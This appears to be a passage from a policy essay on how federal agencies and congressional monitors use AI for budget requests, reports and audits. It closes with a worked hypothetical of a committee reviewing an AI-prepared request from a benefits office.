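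FEMA's tool may still be running. Homeland Security updated its public list of AI uses in July 2026, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) names four uses retired since January, which do not include FEMA's tool. This is weak evidence, because the department also deleted another entry without explanation.

A tool that drafts answers to committee questions from an agency's budget justification gives the agency almost no informational advantage over committee staff, who can load the same document into their own model. But staff may learn less from asking questions. They often write to an agency because the justification left something out, and a draft based on it can only repeat what they have already read. The agency's human reviewers could add what they know, if they still have the time and the habit. A committee could check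 whether they do by including a few questions that the justification doesn't answer.

Finance offices also use AI to track what Congress requires of them. AGA DC Chapter's *AI in Action!* (2026), a set of training slides for government finance staff, includes a table of ten reports and briefings that Congress required from Homeland Security, with the responsible office, due date and legal text for each. The table lists three of the ten under the Office of Inspector General, but the legal text for two of those names other officials, the chief financial officer and the under secretary for management. Anyone who read the legal text would catch the mistake, but a department that relied on the listed office could miss a deadline.

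Congress would benefit from a tracking tool that worked. Pentagon officials told GAO that the office in charge of congressional reports needed as long as three to six months to identify what Congress had asked for (*Defense Management*, 2022).

### Drafting reports to Congress

In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that AI could take five hours to draft a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Michael described loading "all the papers" into the tool and having it write the report. Another official, Jacob Glassman, had earlier told an audience that a short-staffed team produced a report this way in about a week and called it "the best report we've written in the past five years".

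Neither official named the report, so outsiders cannot compare it with the previous year's version. Michael's figures also sound more like an illustration than a measurement. Even if they are exact, they measure only staff time, and a draft written quickly can still be wrong. Rogelberg notes that it is still unclear whether the work is any good, and the Pentagon did not respond to a request for comment.

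The only check in the public accounts is a general rule, reported in TechRadar's *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can*, that staff must review what the AI produces before they submit it and are responsible for the result. The officials did not mention an error rate, a second reader or a comparison with the underlying records. It is also unclear whether the five hours include the review. If a report contained 400 factual claims and a reviewer needed five minutes to trace each one to its source, the review alone would take about 33 hours. AI would still save most of the 200 hours, but less than Michael suggested.

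Checking a draft against its source papers would not catch errors in the papers themselves. The Pentagon has never passed a full financial audit, so an AI system could summarize its records faithfully and still give Congress false figures. Staff who spend weeks collecting numbers by hand may notice that two offices report different figures for the same contract. An AI system may detect this too, perhaps more often, but someone has to instruct it to report the conflict instead of choosing one figure.

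Michael's frustration with the workload is understandable. Press accounts say the number of reports the Pentagon owes Congress each year rose from about 500 in 2000 to 1,400 in 2020. GAO, citing Pentagon data, instead counts new reporting requirements, which rose from 513 in fiscal 2000 to 1,429 in fiscal 2020. That count can differ from the number of reports finished in a year, since an older requirement may still call for an annual report.

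If AI saved 195 hours on each of 1,429 reports, it would save about 279,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 140 people. The Pentagon has about 3.5 million personnel, so savings of this size would hardly affect its budget. The quality of the reports therefore matters far more to Congress than the hours saved.

Michael also complained that the reports are repetitive and that only a handful of people read them. Congress could reasonably drop the ones nobody uses, but some of the few readers are appropriations staff, for whom a mandated report can be the only source of cost information. The spending plan that appropriators demanded for Golden Dome is one such report. Errors may also go unnoticed for years when so few people read a report.

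The use of AI to write drafts is likely to spread, whatever their quality. The number of Pentagon personnel using commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to Michael.

### Estimating costs

There is much less evidence that AI estimates costs. The AGA slides list budget scoring and budget briefings among the uses of AI in finance offices. "Scoring" usually means estimating how a proposal would affect the budget, but an office might also score competing requests to rank them, and it is unclear from the heading which the speakers meant. Two of the three speakers were former agency finance officials who now work for a contractor, so they may have had products to promote.

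The most detailed plans come from the Department of Defense. Its *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform Implementation Report* (2025) sets out 26 changes to how the department prepares and carries out its budget. By the end of fiscal 2025, a central system was supposed to fill in the staffing tables in budget documents automatically. By the end of fiscal 2026, the department planned to start adding AI to that system to raise productivity and give users new ways to work with the data.

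Neither step would have AI produce an estimate. A program that copies staff numbers from one database into many tables could make requests easier to check, because the numbers should then match across tables. The plan is dated January 16, 2025, four days before a new administration took office, and it does not show that the department carried out either step.

The plan's more important effect would be on what each side knows about spending. The department intended to report some of its spending daily instead of monthly, and to report individual programs and transactions instead of totals for each budget line. In spring 2024 it had given a small number of congressional staff access to SUNvana, a data portal that contains some spending data. Few used it, and the department set out to learn why.

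Meanwhile, the department wanted to merge budget lines. It argued that the number of lines had grown over the past decade because specific projects tended to get their own lines for transparency, and that this structure limits its flexibility during the year. In December 2024 it approved an Army pilot to combine lines for drones and defenses against them, although the Senate's defense appropriators had directed it to keep the existing structure for fiscal 2026.

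Together, these changes could give the department more detail about its costs and Congress less, even if AI never estimated anything. A good portal could more than make up for the merged lines by letting staff see the underlying transactions. But appropriators now get the breakdown in every request, and they would be trading it for access that the department controls.

Deloitte proposes another use of AI that could make slack harder to see. It estimates that agencies return about $24 billion a year to the Treasury, partly because nobody noticed in time that a contract or grant would not use all its money. The proposed AI system would predict these leftovers early enough for agencies to spend the money on something else. That could prevent waste, but unspent money is one of the few signs of an overlarge budget that outsiders can see, and it would disappear if an agency always found another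 use for the money. Appropriators could require agencies to report the predicted leftovers before reusing them.

### Choosing what to fund

Deloitte's proposal for "scenario planning" comes closest to describing an AI-run agency. The system would forecast factors such as staff turnover, compare past plans with actual spending and suggest how to divide money among competing programs. Deloitte says finance chiefs could adopt such a system but names no agency that has.

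AI has had more influence over grants that Congress has already funded. Rogelberg reports that court documents show the Department of Government Efficiency used ChatGPT to flag funding linked to diversity programs and cancelled a museum's $350,000 grant to replace its heating and air conditioning. An agency within the Department of Health and Human Services uses AI to identify grants that conflict with the president's orders on diversity.

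OMB wants a broader tool. At a House hearing on June 30, 2026, Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez asked OMB's director, Russell Vought, whether OMB was building an AI system to flag grants that did not fit the president's agenda. Vought said OMB was working on technology, including AI, that agencies would use together with OMB, and that the technology would not replace the officials who make the decisions. FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants* (2026) reports that Vought did not think the government had awarded a contract for such a tool yet and said that no one had used one to flag grants.

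Some agencies already use narrower tools. One at the Department of Labor checks grant documents for anomalies, delays and rule violations, and compares each grantee's quarterly performance with the terms of the original award. According to a department document, the tool's findings are advisory and people make every decision. That provides some protection, but if staff look closely only at the grants the tool flags, the tool still has a large influence on which grantees lose money.

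Vought also wanted AI to collect and assess GAO's reports and to process public spending data for OMB's budget examiners. The examiners could use the help. OMB's fiscal 2027 request assumed 25 fewer staff, for a total of 470, and Vought described some examiners' workloads as "astronomical", according to an unofficial transcript, HillGenius' *Oversight Hearing* (2026). Better tools might let the examiners find more padding before a request reached Congress. But OMB's review is confidential, so appropriators would not learn what the examiners had found or which costs they had let through for political reasons.

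Gluesenkamp Perez objected that an AI system is not accountable to Congress and cannot necessarily be audited. The objection would be even stronger for a system that chose what went into a budget request, because it might be that no one outside the executive branch knows a project was considered and left out. The recipient of a canceled grant, by contrast, knows about the cancellation and can sue, and the lawsuit can reveal that the agency used ChatGPT.

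### What the federal count leaves out

Most civilian agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The latest governmentwide count, released in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies in 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105 percent rise from 1,757 the year before. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a smaller increase, which implies a 2024 count of about 2,100. The two outlets probably used different versions of the 2024 inventory.

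The total is a poor measure of how much agencies use AI. Only 1,818 of the uses were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), and agencies had retired about 9 percent of the full list. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, which the agency attributed to fuller reporting of research projects rather than a change in its use of AI.

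GAO's figures on generative AI, the kind that writes text, are more relevant to budget work. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the number of uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. About 61 percent were for internal support, which includes finance but also personnel, procurement and computer systems. More than half of the 282 were still being planned, bought or developed.

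Agencies could use AI to write budget requests without the inventory showing it. The Pentagon, which has the largest agency budget that Congress sets each year, does not have to take part. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also lets agencies report widely used commercial products together instead of listing every task that employees do with them. More than three-quarters of large agencies had given at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot in 2025, according to OMB's Eric Ueland. A budget analyst at one of them could ask a chatbot what a new field office should cost and put the answer in the request, and the inventory might not list that use.

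The government's AI safety rules would probably not reveal such a use either. Agencies have to test a system before deployment and monitor its effects if it is "high-impact", meaning it is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A tool that estimates an agency's rent or payroll would rarely qualify. Congress could get better information by requiring each budget justification to identify which figures AI produced and who checked them.

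### The price of AI tools

Federal agencies have adopted AI partly because Google and other companies agreed in 2025 to supply it at a discount. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, later warned that introductory deals with AI companies were expiring, and he expected federal use of AI to slow over the following eight to ten months, according to ExecutiveGov. Many companies charge by the token, a small piece of text, so an agency's bill grows with use. Thomas said agencies were starting to limit how many tokens employees could use each day, as private companies had done.

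Higher AI prices would probably not stop agencies from using AI to answer questions. A 500-page justification might contain 330,000 tokens. If FEMA's tool reread the document for each of 3,750 questions a year, it would process about 1.2 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $6,000, far less than the cost of thousands of hours of staff time. Simulating an agency's caseload thousands of times to estimate next year's costs could be much more expensive, so prices may delay AI-run agencies more than AI-drafted reports.

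Thomas suggested that agencies limit the cost by using models they can run on their own computers, although foreign developers make many of these and federal use of them is restricted. If an agency switched models to save money, its requests would be harder to judge, because the old model's record of accurate or inflated forecasts would be little help in judging the new one's. Agencies can also have to switch for political reasons. By April 2026 the administration had ordered them to stop using software from Anthropic, whose Claude models appeared 25 times in the inventory.

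Justin Herman of Cognition, an AI company, recommended fixed-price contracts tied to results, because contracts that charge only for use encourage more use. For a budget system, paying the contractor for accurate forecasts would encourage honest estimates, but paying it according to how much of the request Congress granted would give it a reason to let the system inflate the request.

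## AI in the oversight bodies: trials, deployments and proposals

Monitors can buy much the same AI tools as agencies, but they need to know how often a tool is wrong before they use it to question a budget. Most of what they have published about their tools is descriptive. The clearest figure comes from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress but does not monitor agency budgets.

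### The bill-summary trial

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) cannot keep up with writing the bill summaries on Congress's public website. It has 12 summary writers for the more than 14,000 bills introduced in the current Congress, according to FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform*. In June 2026 the service's director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that CRS had tested six AI models on about 1,000 bills. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* reports that less than 3 percent of the results met the service's standards.

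The public accounts do not name the six models and differ on when the tests took place. FedScoop describes two years of tests. First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*, an issue of a newsletter about Congress, reports that the six products had come out over two years, and that Donfried's written testimony dated the tests to fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. The service used free versions of popular products. If the newsletter's dates are right, the result is weak evidence about current models. The service plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal 2027, which should provide better evidence.

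Employees reviewed 3,000 summaries, an average of three per bill, so the six models cannot all have summarized every bill. To pass, a summary had to be accurate, coherent, relevant and objective enough to publish, and at most about 90 were. A test with four parts can produce a very low pass rate from work that is only mediocre. If a summary had a 42 percent chance of meeting each standard, and the chances were independent, it would meet all four only

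0.42⁴ ≈ 0.031

of the time. The real standards probably overlap, so this is only an illustration, but the other 97 percent of the summaries need not have been useless. First Branch Forecast notes that the hearing revealed little about how the service ran the tests. It would help to know how many first drafts by human analysts pass the same review.

How well AI summarizes bills is an imperfect guide to how well it would analyze budgets. As Donfried explained, a summary has to describe both what a bill does and how it would change existing law, which takes legal knowledge that the bill's text may not supply. Much of a budget check consists of comparing numbers, which is easier for a computer to get right. But the text of a bill is public, while many of the records behind a budget request stay with the agency.

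Mistakes are also more harmful to the service, because it publishes its summaries as authoritative and a bad one damages its reputation. Appropriations staff could benefit from a private list of suspicious budget lines even if most of the suspicions were wrong. If each line takes an hour to check and one in ten uncovers $100,000 of padding, staff find an average of $10,000 of padding per hour of checking.

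A smaller pilot had promising results, according to George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2025). Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick used ChatGPT and Grok to analyze a major defense acquisition bill. The models had to analyze past defense reforms, predict legal challenges, synthesize research and draft notes, and an expert panel that included Senate Armed Services Committee staff examined the output. These results do not contradict the larger trial, because the pilot covered one bill instead of 1,000 and notes for experts don't have to be ready to publish. Together, the two trials suggest that AI was more useful for preparing staff work than for replacing it.

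The Congressional Research Service seems to have reached the same conclusion. Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that the service was now breaking the work into steps and looking for ones that AI could do, such as identifying which bills are about to reach the floor, according to the committee's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. It plans seven such uses. It already has a program that finds similar passages in different bills, which First Branch Forecast considers very sophisticated and underused. A similar program could help appropriators find paragraphs that an agency has copied from one year's budget justification into the next.

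Confidentiality is another obstacle. The service's parent, the Library of Congress, wants $5.4 million for a secure AI platform because it cannot safely use confidential data without one. That is about a tenth of what the two appropriations committees cost in a year. The library's acting head, Robert Newlen, said it would be willing to lead development of a platform for all of Congress. Appropriations staff would need a similar platform before giving an AI system an agency's payroll or contract files.

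### What the monitors use

GAO has the most advanced program of the four monitors. In 2024 it told Congress that it had begun deploying a language model to synthesize its past reports, help with editing and scan congressional documents. MeriTalk reported in August 2025 that GAO was preparing to expand the use of its own model, which MeriTalk identifies as Galileo. But in its public list of AI tools, dated March 2026, GAO still classes a generative AI tool for its staff, probably Galileo, as a late-stage prototype.

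Five tools on the list are in operation. One converts documents into tables that a computer can analyze. Another searches new laws for audits that GAO must carry out. A third sorts public comments by theme, and a fourth summarizes GAO's survey of its own employees. The fifth searches the annual audits that large recipients of federal grants must file, and predicts where problems are likely. GAO staff had earlier described this kind of prediction as a way to anticipate persistent weaknesses instead of reacting to them. None of the five estimates what an agency's service should cost, but the document converter would be useful for reading budget justifications.

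The list includes no error rates. GAO requires people to review AI output before it informs an audit, and the output must rest on verifiable sources. This should catch invented facts but, as with FEMA's budget tool, not errors in the sources themselves. Such errors are a serious problem for GAO. Gene Dodaro, its head at the time, told senators in April 2025 that the quality of agencies' data "is not good", according to MeriTalk.

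GAO is also developing a prototype that looks for unclaimed benefits from its past recommendations. This may make its reports to Congress more complete, but it could also raise the total financial benefits GAO reports in a year when its auditors found no more waste than before. Anyone using that total to judge whether AI had improved GAO's audits would need to subtract the benefits that the tool had only helped to count.

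The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives less detail. Its fiscal 2027 request lists AI platforms among the many items that make up most of its $11.4 million of nonpersonnel costs, but does not price them separately. The House has an AI-based program, the Comparative Print Suite, that shows how a bill would change current law. In 2024 officials planned to give more CBO employees access to it so that they could produce cost estimates faster, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023), a series of reports that continued into 2024. This would help CBO with its usual work on bills, but not with judging whether an agency is asking for too much.

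Little is public about which AI tools appropriations staff use. Across the whole House, offices and committees spent $113,580 on ChatGPT and $13,160 on Claude in the year to March 31, 2026, according to 24.kg's *ChatGPT стал лидером в Конгрессе США*, a Russian-language article based on TechCrunch's reporting. Together, that is about half the cost of one GAO employee. The figures leave out free accounts and AI features in other software, so they understate how much staff use AI. Still, so small a total suggests that the House has bought general chatbots for individual offices rather than a system for auditing agencies. Democratic offices spent more than three times as much as Republican ones. If that gap extends to the appropriations committee, the two parties' staff may be reviewing the same budget requests with different tools.

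Inspectors general have concentrated on improper payments. Their committee on pandemic spending runs an analytics center that looks for fraud across programs. In 2025 Congress extended the committee and its center for nine years, as Brown told senators, although GAO had recommended making the center permanent. The best-documented result in this field is from the Treasury, which was given temporary access, for three years, to Social Security's full list of deaths. In 2024, the first year, the access helped the Treasury identify, prevent or recover $109 million in payment errors.

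That is less than 0.05 percent of GAO's low estimate of annual federal fraud losses, $233 billion, but checking payments against a list of deaths costs little, and Congress has made access to the list permanent. The total does not show how often the match wrongly flagged a living person. The match is also a poor model for finding padding in budget requests, because it works by comparing payments with another database, and no database lists how many employees a benefits office really needs.

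#### Audit offices abroad

Brazil's federal audit court has longer experience with automated review. Its program Alice reads new federal tender notices every day and alerts auditors to possible irregularities early enough for officials to correct or cancel the purchase. Congress would need the same kind of early warning for budget requests. However, tender notices arrive all year in a fairly regular format, whereas budget justifications are mostly explanatory text and reach appropriators once a year.

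The United Kingdom's National Audit Office and the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway wrote a shared guide to auditing other organisations' machine-learning systems, first published in 2020. GAO has its own framework for auditing AI, and Dodaro said in 2025 that GAO had tripled the number of staff working on AI. Auditors of an AI-run agency would have to test the system that produced the budget estimate, so these skills would matter more than reading documents faster.

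### Proposals for AI-assisted oversight

The most ambitious proposal, legal scholar Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), starts from the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need experts to handle complex problems, but courts, legislators and the public then struggle to understand the experts' work. The law has responded mainly with procedural requirements that agencies keep records and give reasons. Reviewers check that agencies did so because they cannot easily check whether the decision was right. These requirements have themselves become a burden. A recent change to one number in an air pollution standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

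Caputo argues that AI could help overseers examine the substance of a decision by translating technical material and finding the assumptions that a conclusion depends on. This would make audits cheaper and might make them more reliable. Caputo proposes three legal changes to make this possible.

| Proposal | What it requires | A possible use in budget review |
|---|---|---|
| Model and System Dossier | A record of each AI system's purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions | Attach it to the budget justification |
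| Material-model-change trigger | New procedure when an update to a system amounts to a change in the rule it applies | List every figure that changes when the agency updates its system |
| Deference to audit | Courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI to set standards | Give less scrutiny to estimates from a system with a good record |

The last column goes beyond Caputo's proposals, which center on court review of agency decisions. A court can send a regulation back if the agency's record is inadequate, but an inadequate budget justification normally gives nobody grounds to sue, so appropriators would have to enforce the requirements themselves. They already tell agencies how to format their justifications, and could ask for a dossier without waiting for a new doctrine.

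Deference to audit may appeal to a small staff because one evaluation of a system can support many decisions. Caputo therefore expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the volume of agency work, which would help a committee with many budget lines to review. But an evaluation covers the system only as it was when tested. An agency could pass with neutral instructions and then tell the system to make the strongest case for full funding. For budget work, a dossier would therefore need to include the instructions behind each request and a log that the agency could not edit.

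Caputo believes current systems could support the basic design, with legal safeguards and testing for each field. Caputo also speculates that advances in AI safety research might one day let overseers verify an AI system's reasoning in ways that are impossible with human officials. Appropriators should not count on that for the next few budgets.

A Washington Post opinion piece listed in RealClearPolitics' *AI Breaks Another Washington Monopoly* (2026) predicts that CBO will face more competition than ever and says this will be good for both Congress and CBO. Rival estimates can expose weak assumptions, but they would be less useful if most of the rivals used the same few models, which tend to share mistakes. A party that disliked CBO's figure would also find it easier to produce another one.

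In 2023 the House was considering a more modest pilot, a language model for Congress alone that would draw on public appropriations and spending data. This would be close to what appropriations staff need for a first reading of a budget request. Like all these proposals, it would let Congress examine an agency more closely but could not make members willing to do so.

### An AI-assisted review of one request

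The imaginary benefits office shows what such a review might involve. Last year it decided a million claims for $60 million. Its AI system has now prepared a request for $69.3 million to decide 1.1 million claims, and the agency head has signed it.

| Part of the request | Amount | How the system calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims staff | $45.0 million | 45 minutes per claim and 1,650 working hours per person, which requires 500 people at $90,000 each |
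| Recruiting and training | $3.0 million | 20 percent of staff leave each year, and each replacement costs $30,000 |
| Laptops | $0.7 million | 500 at $1,400 each |
| Buildings, computing and other costs | $20.6 million | Last year's $20 million plus 3 percent |

The committee's own AI system would first reconcile the request with past spending. Suppose last year's budget justification included $1 million to move an office. The move is finished, but the agency's system added 3 percent to last year's total, so the new request still includes $1.03 million for it. Staff could find this mistake using only public documents. GAO's tool for converting documents into tables already does part of this work, and Epoch AI's tests suggest that models are suited to such clearly defined tasks. However, no monitor has published an error rate for the whole task, and the comparison would be much harder if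 the agency had merged or renamed its budget lines. Matching the request to payroll and invoices would also require the agency's own accounts.

The system could then compare unit prices. If other agencies pay $1,000 for a similar laptop, the office could save $200,000, or about 0.3 percent of its request. Public contract records would supply some of the prices, but many contracts list only one total for several goods and services, so staff might need invoices from the agencies that bought the laptops. Staff would also need to check the quantity, because officials in the Indonesian road audits had reported honest prices but false quantities. Only the office's equipment register would show whether 500 people need new laptops this year.

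Most of the money is in the estimate for claims staff. The committee's system should rebuild that estimate without using the agency's answer. If it started from last year's staff and claims, it would get 45 minutes per claim again, including any slack in that figure. The regional offices' records would be a better source. If the median office takes 40 minutes per claim, the work needs about 444 people and costs $40 million, $5 million less than the request. The slower offices may have harder claims, so the system would have to compare similar cases before anyone called the difference slack.

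The agency holds those regional records, so the committee would probably need help from GAO or the inspector general to get them. None of the tools on GAO's list rebuilds an estimate this way.

Next, the monitors would rerun the agency's model with different assumptions. If personnel records show that 12 percent of staff leave each year instead of 20 percent, recruiting and training should cost $1.8 million, not $3 million. If claims grow by 4 percent instead of 10 percent, the office needs about 473 claims staff, which saves another $2.5 million. These changes show oversight staff which assumptions are worth arguing about, though neither proves that the agency was dishonest.

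The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) offers a small precedent for this step. It has published a workbook that lets users change four economic variables and see how its projections would differ, according to a summary in Criminal Law Library Blog's *Congressional cost estimates*. CBO's *Transparency at CBO* (2026) also includes among its stated aims helping readers judge how estimates might change under other conditions. But CBO chose to publish its workbook. The benefits office or its contractor would control the budget system, and Congress has no general right to use it. Monitors would need the version that produced the request, with the same data and instructions, because a cleaned-up copy could give different answers.

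Some padding would go undetected in all these comparisons, so the committee should also audit some budget lines at random. Suppose the request contains 40 detailed lines and the agency has padded five of them. If the committee audits eight lines at random, it has about a 69 percent chance of including at least one padded line. If the agency has put all its padding into one line, the chance falls to 20 percent, but a single heavily padded line should be easier to detect with the other checks.

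A tool like GAO's predictive one could be used to choose extra lines by risk, but it shouldn't replace the random draw. A tool that learns from past audit findings will tend to send auditors back to where they found problems before, and an agency with similar software could predict which lines the tool would choose. The draw should take place after the agency submits its request.

GAO or the inspector general would then need to get timesheets, invoices and contracts for the chosen lines from the agency. Random audits have the strongest field evidence of any step in this review, from Indonesia and Brazil, but those audits covered money that officials were spending or had already spent. They also took time, and the House's calendar leaves little, so auditors might have to start with last year's spending on the same lines.

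Finally, the system would give its findings to committee staff, who have very little time to check them. If appropriations staff divided their working year according to the money they review, this request would get about 20 hours. Checking thirty findings at half an hour each would take 15 of those hours. The system therefore has to rank its findings, and ranking them by dollar amount alone would put the least certain one first. The gap between regional offices is worth up to $5 million but has several possible explanations, whereas anyone with last year's justification can confirm the $1.03 million for the finished move in a few minutes.

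Staff should not just add up the amounts either. Faster decisions would save $5 million and slower growth in claims would save $2.5 million, but the two together would save only $7.2 million, because faster decisions save less when there are fewer claims. For each finding, the system should give the amount, the page or record that supports it, and any other finding it overlaps with. GAO's rule on human review would apply here, and the bill-summary trial is a good reason to follow it.

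The agency should get a chance to reply, since its officials may know of a change in the law that makes claims slower to decide. The committee could cut the money for the move right away and use the hearing to ask why half the regional offices need more than 40 minutes per claim. If the official who signed the request cannot answer, the committee could approve less money for staff than requested and require monthly reports on the number of claims waiting and the share decided wrongly.
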